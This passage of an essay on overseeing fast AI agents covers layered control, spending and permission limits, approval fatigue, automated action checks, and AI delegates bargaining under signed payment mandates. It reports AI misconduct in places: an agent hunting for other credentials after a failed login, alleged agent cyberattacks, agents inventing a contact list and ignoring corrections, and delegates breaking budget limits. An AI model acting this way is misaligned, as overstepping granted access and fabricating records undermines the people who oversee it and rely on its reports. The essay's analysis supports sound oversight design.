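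The delay also came at the wrong point, before the decisive vote, so for a day people saw what looked like a small donation. The clearest warning sign, the sudden two-thirds majority, appeared only in the transaction that took the money. A day's wait between the vote and its effect would have given the developers time to respond to that majority.

A longer delay would also have slowed the defenders. At an earlier meeting, the Beanstalk developers had defended pausing the system without a vote in another emergency. A vote would have taken at least 24 hours, and by then the problem could have become serious.

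Beanstalk's *BCM Process* sets out the rules the project later adopted. Votes now depend on what people held when voting began, so people can no longer gain votes with a last-minute loan. A passed change takes effect only once five of nine keyholders sign it. During the vote, each keyholder is supposed to test the change on a copy of the system and publicly confirm that it does what its description says. Anyone who neglects these duties for two votes loses the position. This gives keyholders a reason to keep checking even when they never find anything, but they could still confirm a change without testing it.

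Stopping the system is now much quicker than changing it. In an emergency, nine anonymous keyholders, whom the project's founders select, can disable functions without a vote. An automated monitor can also do so without waiting for them if it detects an attack. Depositors therefore have to trust both the keyholders and the monitor.

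## Layered governance: fast decisions inside slowly changed limits

Beanstalk's new rules let a monitor stop the system immediately, but changing the software still requires a vote and five signatures. Many older systems have a similar division, in which a fast inner layer makes individual decisions within limits set by a slower outer layer. People could oversee AI agents the same way, without having to keep up with every action.

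### Why a difference in speed can help

The economist Herbert Simon explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why such a division can work. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through, with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, each room evens out within a few hours, but the rooms still differ from one another for days. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and affects them only through its overall state in the long run. One reading per room is enough to predict the building's temperature over the next few days.

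Engineers build systems like this deliberately. In a lift, an inner loop adjusts the motor to reach a target speed, and an outer loop sets that target based on the distance left to travel. If the motor responds too slowly, the lift is still moving too fast after the outer loop lowers the target, and it overshoots the floor.

A simple model shows how much faster the inner loop has to be. Suppose the motor closes about 63% of any gap between actual and commanded speed within a time *τ*, and the commanded speed is the remaining distance divided by a time *T*. If *x* is the distance travelled and *d* the distance to the floor, then

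*τx*″ + *x*′ = (*d* − *x*)/*T*.

The lift stops without overshooting if *T* is at least 4*τ*. If *T* equals *τ*, it overshoots by about 16% of the distance. Real systems have further delays, such as slow sensors, which can turn an overshoot into swings that keep growing. Engineers therefore usually want the inner loop to be several times faster than the outer one.

By this standard, a very fast AI agent is easy to govern, because it can adapt to a new limit long before its overseer changes the limit again. The overseer's slowness still matters because it affects how much the agent can do between changes.

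### How a power grid divides the work

Power grids have several such layers. A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand at every moment. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value of 50 hertz (60 in North America). The table shows what happens next in continental Europe.

| Time after the failure | What acts | Effect |
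|---|---|---|
| At once | The spinning mass of the generators | Slows the fall in frequency |
| Within 30 seconds | Controllers at individual power stations and batteries | Raise output and stop the fall |
| Within about 5 minutes | The grid operator's central computer | Sets new output targets and restores 50 hertz |
| Within about 15 minutes | Control-room staff | Call on other power stations, which frees the faster reserves |
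| Hours to days | Markets and schedules | Determine which stations run |

The controllers in the second row add output in proportion to the fall in frequency. Together they add 3,000 megawatts if the frequency drops by 0.2 hertz, so if a station that supplies 1,500 megawatts fails, the frequency settles at roughly 49.9 hertz. Each controller can respond without instructions or data on which station failed, because the frequency is the same everywhere and indicates how much more power the grid needs.

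Nobody has to react within seconds, because people decide in advance how much reserve to hold, how strongly it responds, and what happens if it runs out. If the frequency falls to 49 hertz, automatic switches begin to cut off customers to save the rest of the grid.

A fast layer protects only against problems it can detect and correct. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, rising voltage caused generators to disconnect one after another. Automatic switches cut off customers once the frequency fell, but this couldn't prevent the collapse.

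### Slow rules in a constitution

Governments also have layers that move at different speeds. A US president can issue an order within a day, while Congress usually needs months to pass a law. Amending the Constitution requires approval from two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. One amendment, on congressional pay, was proposed in 1789 and ratified in 1992.

Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter about cooperation between people and AI systems, recommends the US Constitution as a model. The Constitution gave officials no more power than their jobs required and set institutions against one another, so the system didn't depend on any of them having the right goals. This made government slower, but the chapter argues that the lower risk of tyranny justified the slowness.

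This argument relies mainly on one country's record, which isn't enough to determine how much of its success came from friction. Also, the people the Constitution slowed down all worked at about the same speed. If AI agents act in seconds and only their overseers face delays, friction can keep a dangerous permission in force.

The solution is to make limits slow to loosen but quick to tighten, as Beanstalk eventually did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI agents, as part of a plan to give them legally binding rules that software can enforce. A program that learns from a person's past decisions can reduce an agent's authority on its own, but a person must approve any increase. The plan also limits the reductions, because an agent that suddenly stops work may put its owner in breach of contract.

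### Permissions, budgets and stopping rules

The person responsible for an AI agent can decide in advance what it may access, how much it may spend and when it must stop. Software then checks every action against these limits before the agent takes it. Blycha and colleagues compare this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell her shares. The trades are hers, even though she doesn't see each one.

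Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example in which a programming agent can read files and edit the user's project freely. A second AI model checks riskier actions against a list of rules, which users can adapt. The standard rules block the agent from making mass deletions, sending internal data elsewhere or changing its own permissions.

When the software blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it has to stop and ask the user. If the agent is running unattended, the software shuts it down rather than treating the lack of a reply as approval.

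These limits don't prevent every loss, but they can put a ceiling on it:

exposure = permitted loss per hour × hours needed to notice, decide and stop.

If an agent can lose at most $1,000 an hour and its overseers need 24 hours to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop it, the company risks $24,000. Making the agent ten times faster wouldn't increase that amount, because it would reach its hourly limit sooner and then have to wait.

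If the overseers leave at six on Friday evening and return at nine on Monday morning, the agent runs unsupervised for 63 hours and the exposure rises to at least $63,000. A hundred agents with separate limits could lose $2.4 million in 24 hours. To keep one agent's exposure to $5,000, the company could reduce the response time to five hours or the hourly limit to about $208.

The company could also limit the agent's total losses. If the agent must stop after losing $10,000 until someone renews its budget, the company can't lose more than that, even if nobody checks for a month. This works like TCP's window, except that it limits money rather than data. It fails if people renew the budget without finding out where the money went.

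### Why people approve almost everything

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they read single commands less carefully. These rates don't prove it, because most requests were probably harmless and a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command.

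An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the research company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automatic check blocked 937, or 89%, of the same commands.

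The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures when it made the automatic check the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people can't stay alert through constant requests, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

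The automatic check did worse in an earlier test on real cases, where it missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. Anthropic concedes that someone who already reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the check, and still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

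Besides fatigue, there is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road. In a simulated emergency, students followed robots away from the fire exits. Neither group had a long queue of requests to approve, so a lighter workload alone may not prevent automation bias.

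The column also describes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person in an automated system may absorb the blame when the system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This is a problem for Blycha and colleagues, who want to record every approval under a named person so that careless approvals can be traced. If a company gives a reviewer five seconds per request, the record will make her look responsible for the company's decision.

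### In, on and over the loop

A person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, so it can't go ahead if she doesn't respond. A person on the loop watches the system, which keeps running unless she steps in. A person over the loop sets limits and checks results without following each action. Writers don't always use these terms the same way.

Programmers seem to move from the first job to the second as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches in which it works on its own), compared with 5% for new users.

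Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent rather than a loss of oversight. Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this interpretation. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing information or correct something, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users did not commonly interrupt to prevent a dangerous action. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone watching for danger often has less than a minute to recognise it.

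*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes matching the human role to the risk. An AI system could handle data entry alone and moderate online content under supervision, but a person would make the final decisions when it controls a surgical robot or a weapon. This makes sense when the decision can wait, but if a surgical robot's arm slips, no surgeon can approve each correction in time. The surgeon can only set limits for the arm beforehand, so some of the riskiest tasks also need a fast automated layer that acts within limits set by people.

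The European Union's AI Act allows all three roles. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although the Straits Times column points out that people tend to trust machines even after a warning.

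Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article also doesn't specify how quickly an overseer must be able to notice a fault and stop the system, although the possible loss depends on that time.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that an AI agent doesn't automatically count as high-risk, so many agents may not be covered by Article 14. They also consider the Act's oversight rules poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

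### Harm that stays within every limit

A more basic weakness of limits is that an agent can obey all of them and still do harm. Blycha and colleagues take an example from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, in which an agent runs a profitable online business by dubious means. Neither a spending limit nor a list of approved trading partners would stop such an agent from misleading customers about prices.

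Small losses can also continue for a long time. An agent that wastes $900 an hour never reaches an hourly limit of $1,000, but after a year it has wasted $7.9 million. The exposure is limited to $24,000 only if the overseers notice the fault within a day.

Overseers who read only daily summaries may miss the most important problem, such as serious harm to a few customers. Simon's building needs only one temperature reading per room because heat spreads evenly within each room. Harm to a few customers doesn't spread evenly, so the average customer rating may stay normal. In that case, the system isn't nearly decomposable in the way the overseers need.

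Shared records can also mislead people and agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four AI agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A summary that said "contact list on file" would have been accurate but useless, because the file was empty.

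Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each file and on what evidence. They also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct completed work, and inserting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Blycha and colleagues would add an AI model that checks actions against a general standard, such as not misleading customers, and refers doubtful cases to a person. They would also compare each agent's behaviour with the pattern its legal rules define as compliant, and reduce the agent's authority if it departs from that pattern. But the pattern may miss anything the rules leave out.

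Random checks help against frequent harm. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one action in a million is catastrophic, the same sample has a 0.03% chance of including it.

Reviewers should draw the sample from the original records, because an agent that writes its own summaries can influence what they find. For the same reason, Anthropic's automatic check uses only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations. This makes it harder for the agent to get an action approved by arguing for it, but the check sometimes can't determine where the agent got its information.

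### Actions that nobody can undo

Stopping an agent quickly doesn't help if its first harmful action is permanent. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public service are irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Claude itself classified about a million actions to produce this estimate, and Anthropic often can't see what its customers' systems do afterwards.

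Irreversible actions need approval in advance, which is more practical when they are rare. If the same 0.8% share applied to the billion decisions that Anthropic's own agents make each month, people would have to approve 8 million. At five minutes each, these approvals would take about 4,200 full-time reviewers, compared with half a million to review every decision. A company can reduce the number of approvals further by making more actions reversible, for example by holding emails for ten minutes before sending them or keeping deleted files for a month.

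The limits can also prohibit some actions altogether. Anthropic's automatic check is designed never to let the agent send code or passwords to outsiders. To send them, a user has to turn off auto mode or run the command personally. For the most serious actions, Blycha and colleagues would require approval through two separately managed systems.

The remaining requests can still overwhelm the reviewers, so Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Blycha and colleagues would also limit the total number of requests from a group of agents, because agents that copy themselves could otherwise multiply them. If the group exceeds its limit, the software would reduce the group's authority or stop further copying until people catch up. Reid and colleagues would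 also reserve some decisions for people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the rest.

### When an agent gets round its limits

Unlike a controller in a power station, an AI agent with access to a computer can sometimes raise its own limits. In an example Anthropic based on its own incident records, an agent failed to log in and began to search for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including one that July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Whatever the court decides, an overseer can't rely on limits that work only if the agent respects them.

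Blycha and colleagues therefore place the checks outside the agent. Separate software examines each action before it happens, and the other party to a transaction, such as a bank, runs its own check. Every copy of an agent gets its authority from the original, so cancelling the original's authority also cancels the authority of its copies. Reid and colleagues add that each agent should have a limited lifespan, so that copies stop even if the shutdown signal never reaches them.

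Someone could still run an unregistered copy on their own hardware. Blycha and colleagues accept that their design can't prevent this, but they expect banks and businesses to refuse to deal with such a copy. That would require most banks and businesses to join the scheme, which is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues have not yet measured how much it would reduce harm. The limits will also need regular review, since they can go out of date as AI changes.

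No single safeguard has to be perfect if there are several. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions and fail independently, only one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. Blycha and colleagues recognise that safeguards often fail together, for example when an agent and its monitor use the same model, so they propose using different models and organisations. Even a person and a machine may not fail independently. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of these if their refusals had been independent of the check, but they refused only six.

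## Fast representatives for slow principals

A person (the principal) can also have an AI agent (the delegate) bargain for her, after telling it what she wants and setting limits on what it may agree to. The delegate bargains as fast as the machine on the other side. If both machines reply in one second, the formula for unequal response times gives each side half, whereas a person who took 1,000 seconds to reply would get about a thousandth.

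### Bargaining over things nobody bargains over now

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI delegates to make many deals that people don't attempt today. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little enough time and money. Finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually takes too much of both, so governments impose one rule on everybody.

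In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's delegate announces a price for bringing diesel fumes into the street, and the truck's agent either pays or takes another road. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the delegates drop the price to clear her way. No family could negotiate this itself, because the truck would pass before anyone read the first message. Krier also imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a single price for accepting a factory's emissions.

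Faster talks don't stop people from holding out for more money. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street. Krier would have each homeowner privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software would use the entries to offer everyone the same payment. A homeowner could still gain by exaggerating, though Krier argues otherwise, because a payment that satisfies everyone must be at least as high as the highest entry. If three homeowners truthfully enter $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, the developer pays each of them $30,000. If the third enters $40,000 instead and the developer can afford $120,000 in total, she gains $10,000. Krier's other remedy, a recurring fee proportional to the price a person claims, would discourage exaggeration better.

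Someone also has to decide beforehand whether the truck has a right to pass or the family has a right to clean air, because that determines who pays. Krier leaves this choice to the law and democratic politics. He also wants the state to enforce contracts and to ban what should never be for sale, such as the means to start a pandemic.

A reader commenting on Krier's essay objects that some friction is useful because the effort people make shows what they want. AI has already made it very easy to send tailored job applications in bulk, so employers can now infer less from an application about the applicant's interest.

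### One negotiation from start to finish

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how a delegate might handle a single negotiation. The delegate reads the relevant documents, asks its principal about anything important that it can't predict, and chooses a strategy. After the talks, it returns with a proposal and explains why getting more would be difficult.

Suppose a baker wants a used van. She would pay up to $20,000, and the dealer would sell for $16,000 or more.

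1. On Friday evening she gives her delegate the $20,000 limit and says the van must have a full service history. The delegate asks whether she would accept high mileage, and she says no.
2. The delegate and the dealer's agent exchange offers for 40 seconds and settle on $18,000, halfway between the two limits.
3. The delegate either accepts, and she has bought a van, or it sends her the proposal and she has a day to ratify it.

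If she had bargained herself and taken 1,000 seconds over each reply, the formula would have put the price at $19,996.

The day for ratification needn't weaken her position. The formula depends on how long she takes to refuse an offer and make a counter-offer, and her delegate does both in a second. Ratification delays every possible deal by the same day, so it makes all of them slightly less valuable without changing the split. But if the delegate had to consult her before each counter-offer, her response time would be a day and she would lose nearly everything again.

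Ratification creates a different problem. If the dealer has to hold the van for her, she can spend the day looking for a cheaper one and confirm only if she finds none. She then has a free option, like Alice's in the currency swap, so the dealer will probably ask for a deposit or a shorter deadline. If the dealer doesn't have to hold the van, he may sell it to someone whose delegate can close at once. Either way, competition pushes principals to let their delegates bind them immediately.

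Governments have long negotiated treaties in two steps. Their representatives sign the text, but many treaties bind a state only once it ratifies them, which often requires a vote in parliament. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted it down in 1999. Even before ratifying, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless it makes clear that it won't join. A similar rule could stop the dealer from selling the van during the baker's day. The need for ratification can also strengthen negotiators, who can say that their parliament would reject anything less.

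Parliaments can debate treaties because treaties are rare, but a delegate might bring back 200 deals a day. The principal would probably start approving them without reading them, as the testers of Claude Code seem to have done. Ratification therefore suits a few large deals, but for the many small ones that Krier has in mind, the principal has to authorize the delegate in advance.

### What a signed mandate proves

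A merchant who deals with a delegate needs to know that someone authorised the delegate to pay. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025, and the protocol has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a person who is present sees the final purchase and signs a mandate for it. If she will be absent, she signs an "open" mandate beforehand that sets conditions. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a person asks an agent to buy two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must first state its interpretation of her request, and she confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint. When the agent finds tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own key and presents both mandates. The merchant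 checks the purchase against her conditions, and the payment companies check the payment.

The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a price range, a total budget, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry time. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. It also treats the agent as a possible attacker. A language model may not run the screen where the person signs, and only conventional software with fixed rules may check the mandates. A payment above the person's limit should therefore fail even if the agent deliberately attempts it.

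Her signature proves that she approved the conditions, but not that they describe what she wanted. Under AP2, the agent's developer decides how the agent works out her wishes. A sample mandate in the *A2A Extension* from an earlier version of AP2 contains the request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The mandate names no products or merchants and doesn't require her to confirm the purchase. Software can't check whether the shoes are cool, though it can check the expiry time and whether she can return them.

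A mandate also can't show that the agent bargained well. If suitable tickets were on sale for $400 and the agent paid $990, every check would still pass. A merchant that doubts it can meet the request may bring the person back to confirm, but it has little reason to do so over a price that is too high. AP2 doesn't specify how one agent may pass its authority to another or how to resolve disputes, although the signed records can serve as evidence.

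### Who answers for a delegate

Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that markets of AI agents will need other institutions besides proof of payment. A company has to register before it can sue or be sued, which makes others willing to sign contracts with it, but nothing comparable exists for AI agents.

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make someone accountable. Every agent could have a registered person or company that is liable for whatever it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee or prevent, and it usually limits a principal's liability to acts within the delegate's authority. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" hardly limits that authority. Or an agent could become a legal person, as a corporation is, with assets of its own that a court could seize.

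They also discuss records of agents' past behaviour, and licences for agents working in fields such as law or finance. Records would let traders avoid an agent that had broken contracts. But they could also drive all the business to a few agents with long histories, and some agents might erase or falsify their records.

### Mediators

Forethought would place a neutral AI mediator between the delegates. The baker's delegate tells the mediator that the baker would pay up to $20,000, the dealer's delegate says the dealer would accept as little as $16,000, and the mediator proposes $18,000. The order in which they report doesn't matter, and the mediator keeps both limits confidential.

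But each side can gain by lying. If the baker's delegate reports a limit of $17,000, the mediator proposes $16,500. If the dealer's delegate also lies, by reporting $19,000, the mediator finds no possible deal, and the two sides together lose $4,000. Forethought acknowledges that, according to mathematical impossibility results, a mediator can't remove this temptation entirely without giving up many good deals. It hopes to design mediators for which lying rarely helps.

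The two sides also have to trust whoever runs the mediator. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* proposes running it in a trusted execution environment, hardware that hides data even from the computer's owner and can prove which code is running. Such hardware could prove which model ran, but not that the model was impartial. *Agenda*, a proposal for trade with partially misaligned AI systems, would have each side's delegate bargain inside a secure "negotiation box", because a fair deal may require sharing secrets that the other side could exploit if the talks failed. Forethought thinks that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations doesn't exist yet, and suggests starting with low-stakes questions like the office temperature.

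### Programs that read each other

Delegates could also settle a matter without exchanging offers. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each side submits a program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. Hadfield and Koh list program equilibrium among the new forms of commitment open to AI agents.

In the prisoner's dilemma from Friedman and Oprea's experiment, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 18 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the game is played once and both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 10. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who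 switched gets at most 4. Neither player can therefore gain by switching.

In the laboratory, cooperation relied on players who retaliated within about a second. Here each program contains its retaliation from the start, so reaction time no longer matters. If the deadline allowed it, a person could spend a month writing her program even if the machine wrote its own in a millisecond.

The simple program is fragile, since one extra space in either copy makes both defect. Programs could instead simulate each other, but if each has to finish simulating the other before it chooses, neither ever chooses. One solution is for each program to cooperate 5% of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise to simulate the other and copy its choice. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average. However, an opponent that always defects can exploit the program 5% of the time.

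Program equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and a party that can publish its program first may use it to demand more, which brings back the commitment race. Each side must also be able to read the other's program. A large language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. The other side could inspect a short program around the model, such as one that releases a payment, but not the model's judgment.

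### The gap between principal and delegate

A delegate removes the timing gap between the two bargainers but creates another between itself and its principal. The baker can't follow her delegate's offers in real time any better than she could have followed those of the dealer's machine.

The buyer is still better off with a delegate, because it is supposed to pursue her interests, while the dealer's agent looks for the highest price she will tolerate. A delegate that makes honest mistakes will sometimes overpay and sometimes find a bargain, and her price limit caps the loss. This argument depends on how closely the delegate's aims match hers.

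Instructions always leave gaps. Hadfield and Koh compare instructions to contracts, which can't provide for every case. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude models traded employees' belongings, one delegate, working only from an interview of less than ten minutes, bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another problem, which Forethought considers unsolved, is getting a system to serve someone's real interests instead of pleasing them in the short term. A delegate that reports on its own deals can easily please its principal by praising those deals.

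A delegate's supplier may have other interests. Hadfield and Koh point out that a company supplying agents to competing sellers could offer ones that are good at keeping prices high. And if many people use copies of one model, its mistakes don't cancel out across the market.

Some principals will want a delegate whose aims differ from their own. Schelling showed that a party can gain by sending a negotiator with different incentives, typically someone less desperate for a deal. A principal would have to find a human negotiator like that, but could configure an AI delegate that way. If the baker tells hers never to pay more than $17,000 and the dealer tells his never to accept less than $19,000, they lose a deal both wanted. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which principals destroy the gains they are fighting over.

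Project Deal found no sign of this. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining were not significantly more likely to sell, and they didn't pay less. They sold at higher prices, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. The participants were colleagues trading household items, so the result is weak evidence of how companies would instruct their delegates.

Delegates also break explicit limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. They told the models acting as buyers to refuse any price above a set budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, broke this rule in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, o4-mini in 3.0% and GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%. All these models are now old. A check outside the delegate, like AP2's, would stop such purchases.

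The same check would miss a delegate that stops bargaining too soon. With generous budgets, buyers tended to accept a price as soon as they could afford it, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller than with tight budgets. Part of this difference is automatic, since a buyer who can't afford the list price can only buy at a discount. But some buyers revealed a budget above the list price and then paid more than the list price. A high limit in a mandate may therefore cost the principal money even if the delegate never exceeds it.

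### When one delegate is better than the other

Two delegates that reply equally fast can still differ in skill. Zhu and colleagues first had two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model for its time, negotiate with each other as a baseline. They then replaced one copy with a weaker model. The table shows how the average price changed for the side with the weaker delegate.

| Weaker delegate | As buyer | As seller |
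|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | pays 2.1% more | receives 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pays 2.1% more | receives 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | pays 1.1% more | receives 6.9% less |

These percentages understate the loss to sellers, who still have to cover their costs. If the van cost the dealer $16,000 and he receives 7.6% less than $18,000, his profit falls by more than two-thirds. The figures come from only 39 negotiations that every pair completed, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect expensive property. Only sellers knew the wholesale price, which may be why the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's.

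In December 2025, Project Deal gave 69 Anthropic employees $100 each and a delegate that bought and sold real goods for them without asking for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees exchanged their goods according to one of the Opus-only runs, in which the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

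In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic sells both models and has an interest in showing that the more expensive one does better, but Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with other companies' models.

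The people with the weaker delegate didn't seem to notice, though a difference of a few dollars is easy to overlook. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance. But with so few people, the true share who prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the survey doesn't prove that people can't tell the difference.

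In both experiments the delegates took turns, so a quicker model had no advantage, but the terms they reached were still unequal. Krier expects the cost of delegates to fall towards zero, and suggests that until then governments could give people vouchers for them, much as they provide public defenders. A voucher would help someone who has no delegate, but it wouldn't make a basic delegate as good as the best one, and the results depend on that difference.

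A principal can't judge a price without something to compare it with. Anthropic could measure the loss only because it had run the same market several times. Outside an experiment, the owner of the bike would see a sale at $38 and never hear of the $65. She could ask a second model from another company what the bike should fetch, but she would have to ask before the deal binds her.

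## Can timing rules stop the faster party from dominating?

A seller whose delegate gets $38 for a bike worth $65 has lost money, but the buyer has no power over her. People who worry about very fast AI systems usually fear a worse situation, in which these systems, or the companies that run them, could settle important matters and leave everyone else no effective say. Political philosophers call this kind of power "domination."

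### What domination is

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done more than anyone else to develop the modern idea of domination, holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*). The capacity counts even if nobody uses it. A slave whose kindly master never whips him is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. Learning to read his master's moods can help the slave avoid trouble, but it doesn't make him any freer.

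Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean uncontrolled, not random. One of his examples involves a timing rule. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he doesn't dominate her, because he holds the keys on her terms. If Bob had taken the keys and imposed the same wait himself, he would dominate her. A delay therefore protects people from domination only if they control it.

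Other philosophers, such as Frank Lovett, set a lower standard. They hold that power isn't arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by rules that everyone knows, whoever makes those rules. A company that publishes strict limits for its AI agents and always enforces them could meet Lovett's standard, but it would meet Pettit's only if the people affected had some control over the limits.

Neither standard depends on who gets more. A machine that takes 99.9% of the gains because it replies faster doesn't dominate a person who can refuse and deal with someone else. It would dominate her if it left her 60% but could take the money back at any time. Domination also differs from acting first. Committing first may win a party one negotiation, but a dominating party can let the other side go first and then undo whatever that side did.

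Philosophers disagree about whether software can dominate anyone. Pettit and Lovett think only agents who act on beliefs and desires can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). Others think whole systems can, and point to warehouses where software assigns work, cuts hours and fires workers, who cannot contest its decisions. On Pettit's view, the company dominates these workers through the software, but their position is the same on either view.

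Lovett counts a group as dominating others only if it has solved, or is about to solve, the problem of acting together. Without this condition, everyone would dominate everyone else, because strangers could always gang up. A class of students could drive their professor off campus, but they don't dominate the professor, because no student normally expects the others to join in. Copies of one AI model may come closer to meeting the condition, since they respond alike and can exchange messages within seconds.

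### The case for timing rules

F is again the fast party and S the slow one. The hopeful argument is that F doesn't dominate S, however fast F is, if four conditions hold.

1. Every action of F's that matters to S has to pass a gate, and S sets the pace at which the gate opens.
2. In the time this allows, S or a checker S trusts can tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.
3. Waiting for the check costs less than letting wrong actions through.
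4. F can't alter the gate or influence the people who keep it.

The gate could be a limit on unreviewed actions, a time-lock, or a bank that releases payments only after review. The burden of waiting affects whether the slower party keeps using the gate, because people tend to switch off safeguards that they find too much trouble. It doesn't affect how much power the faster party has while the gate works.

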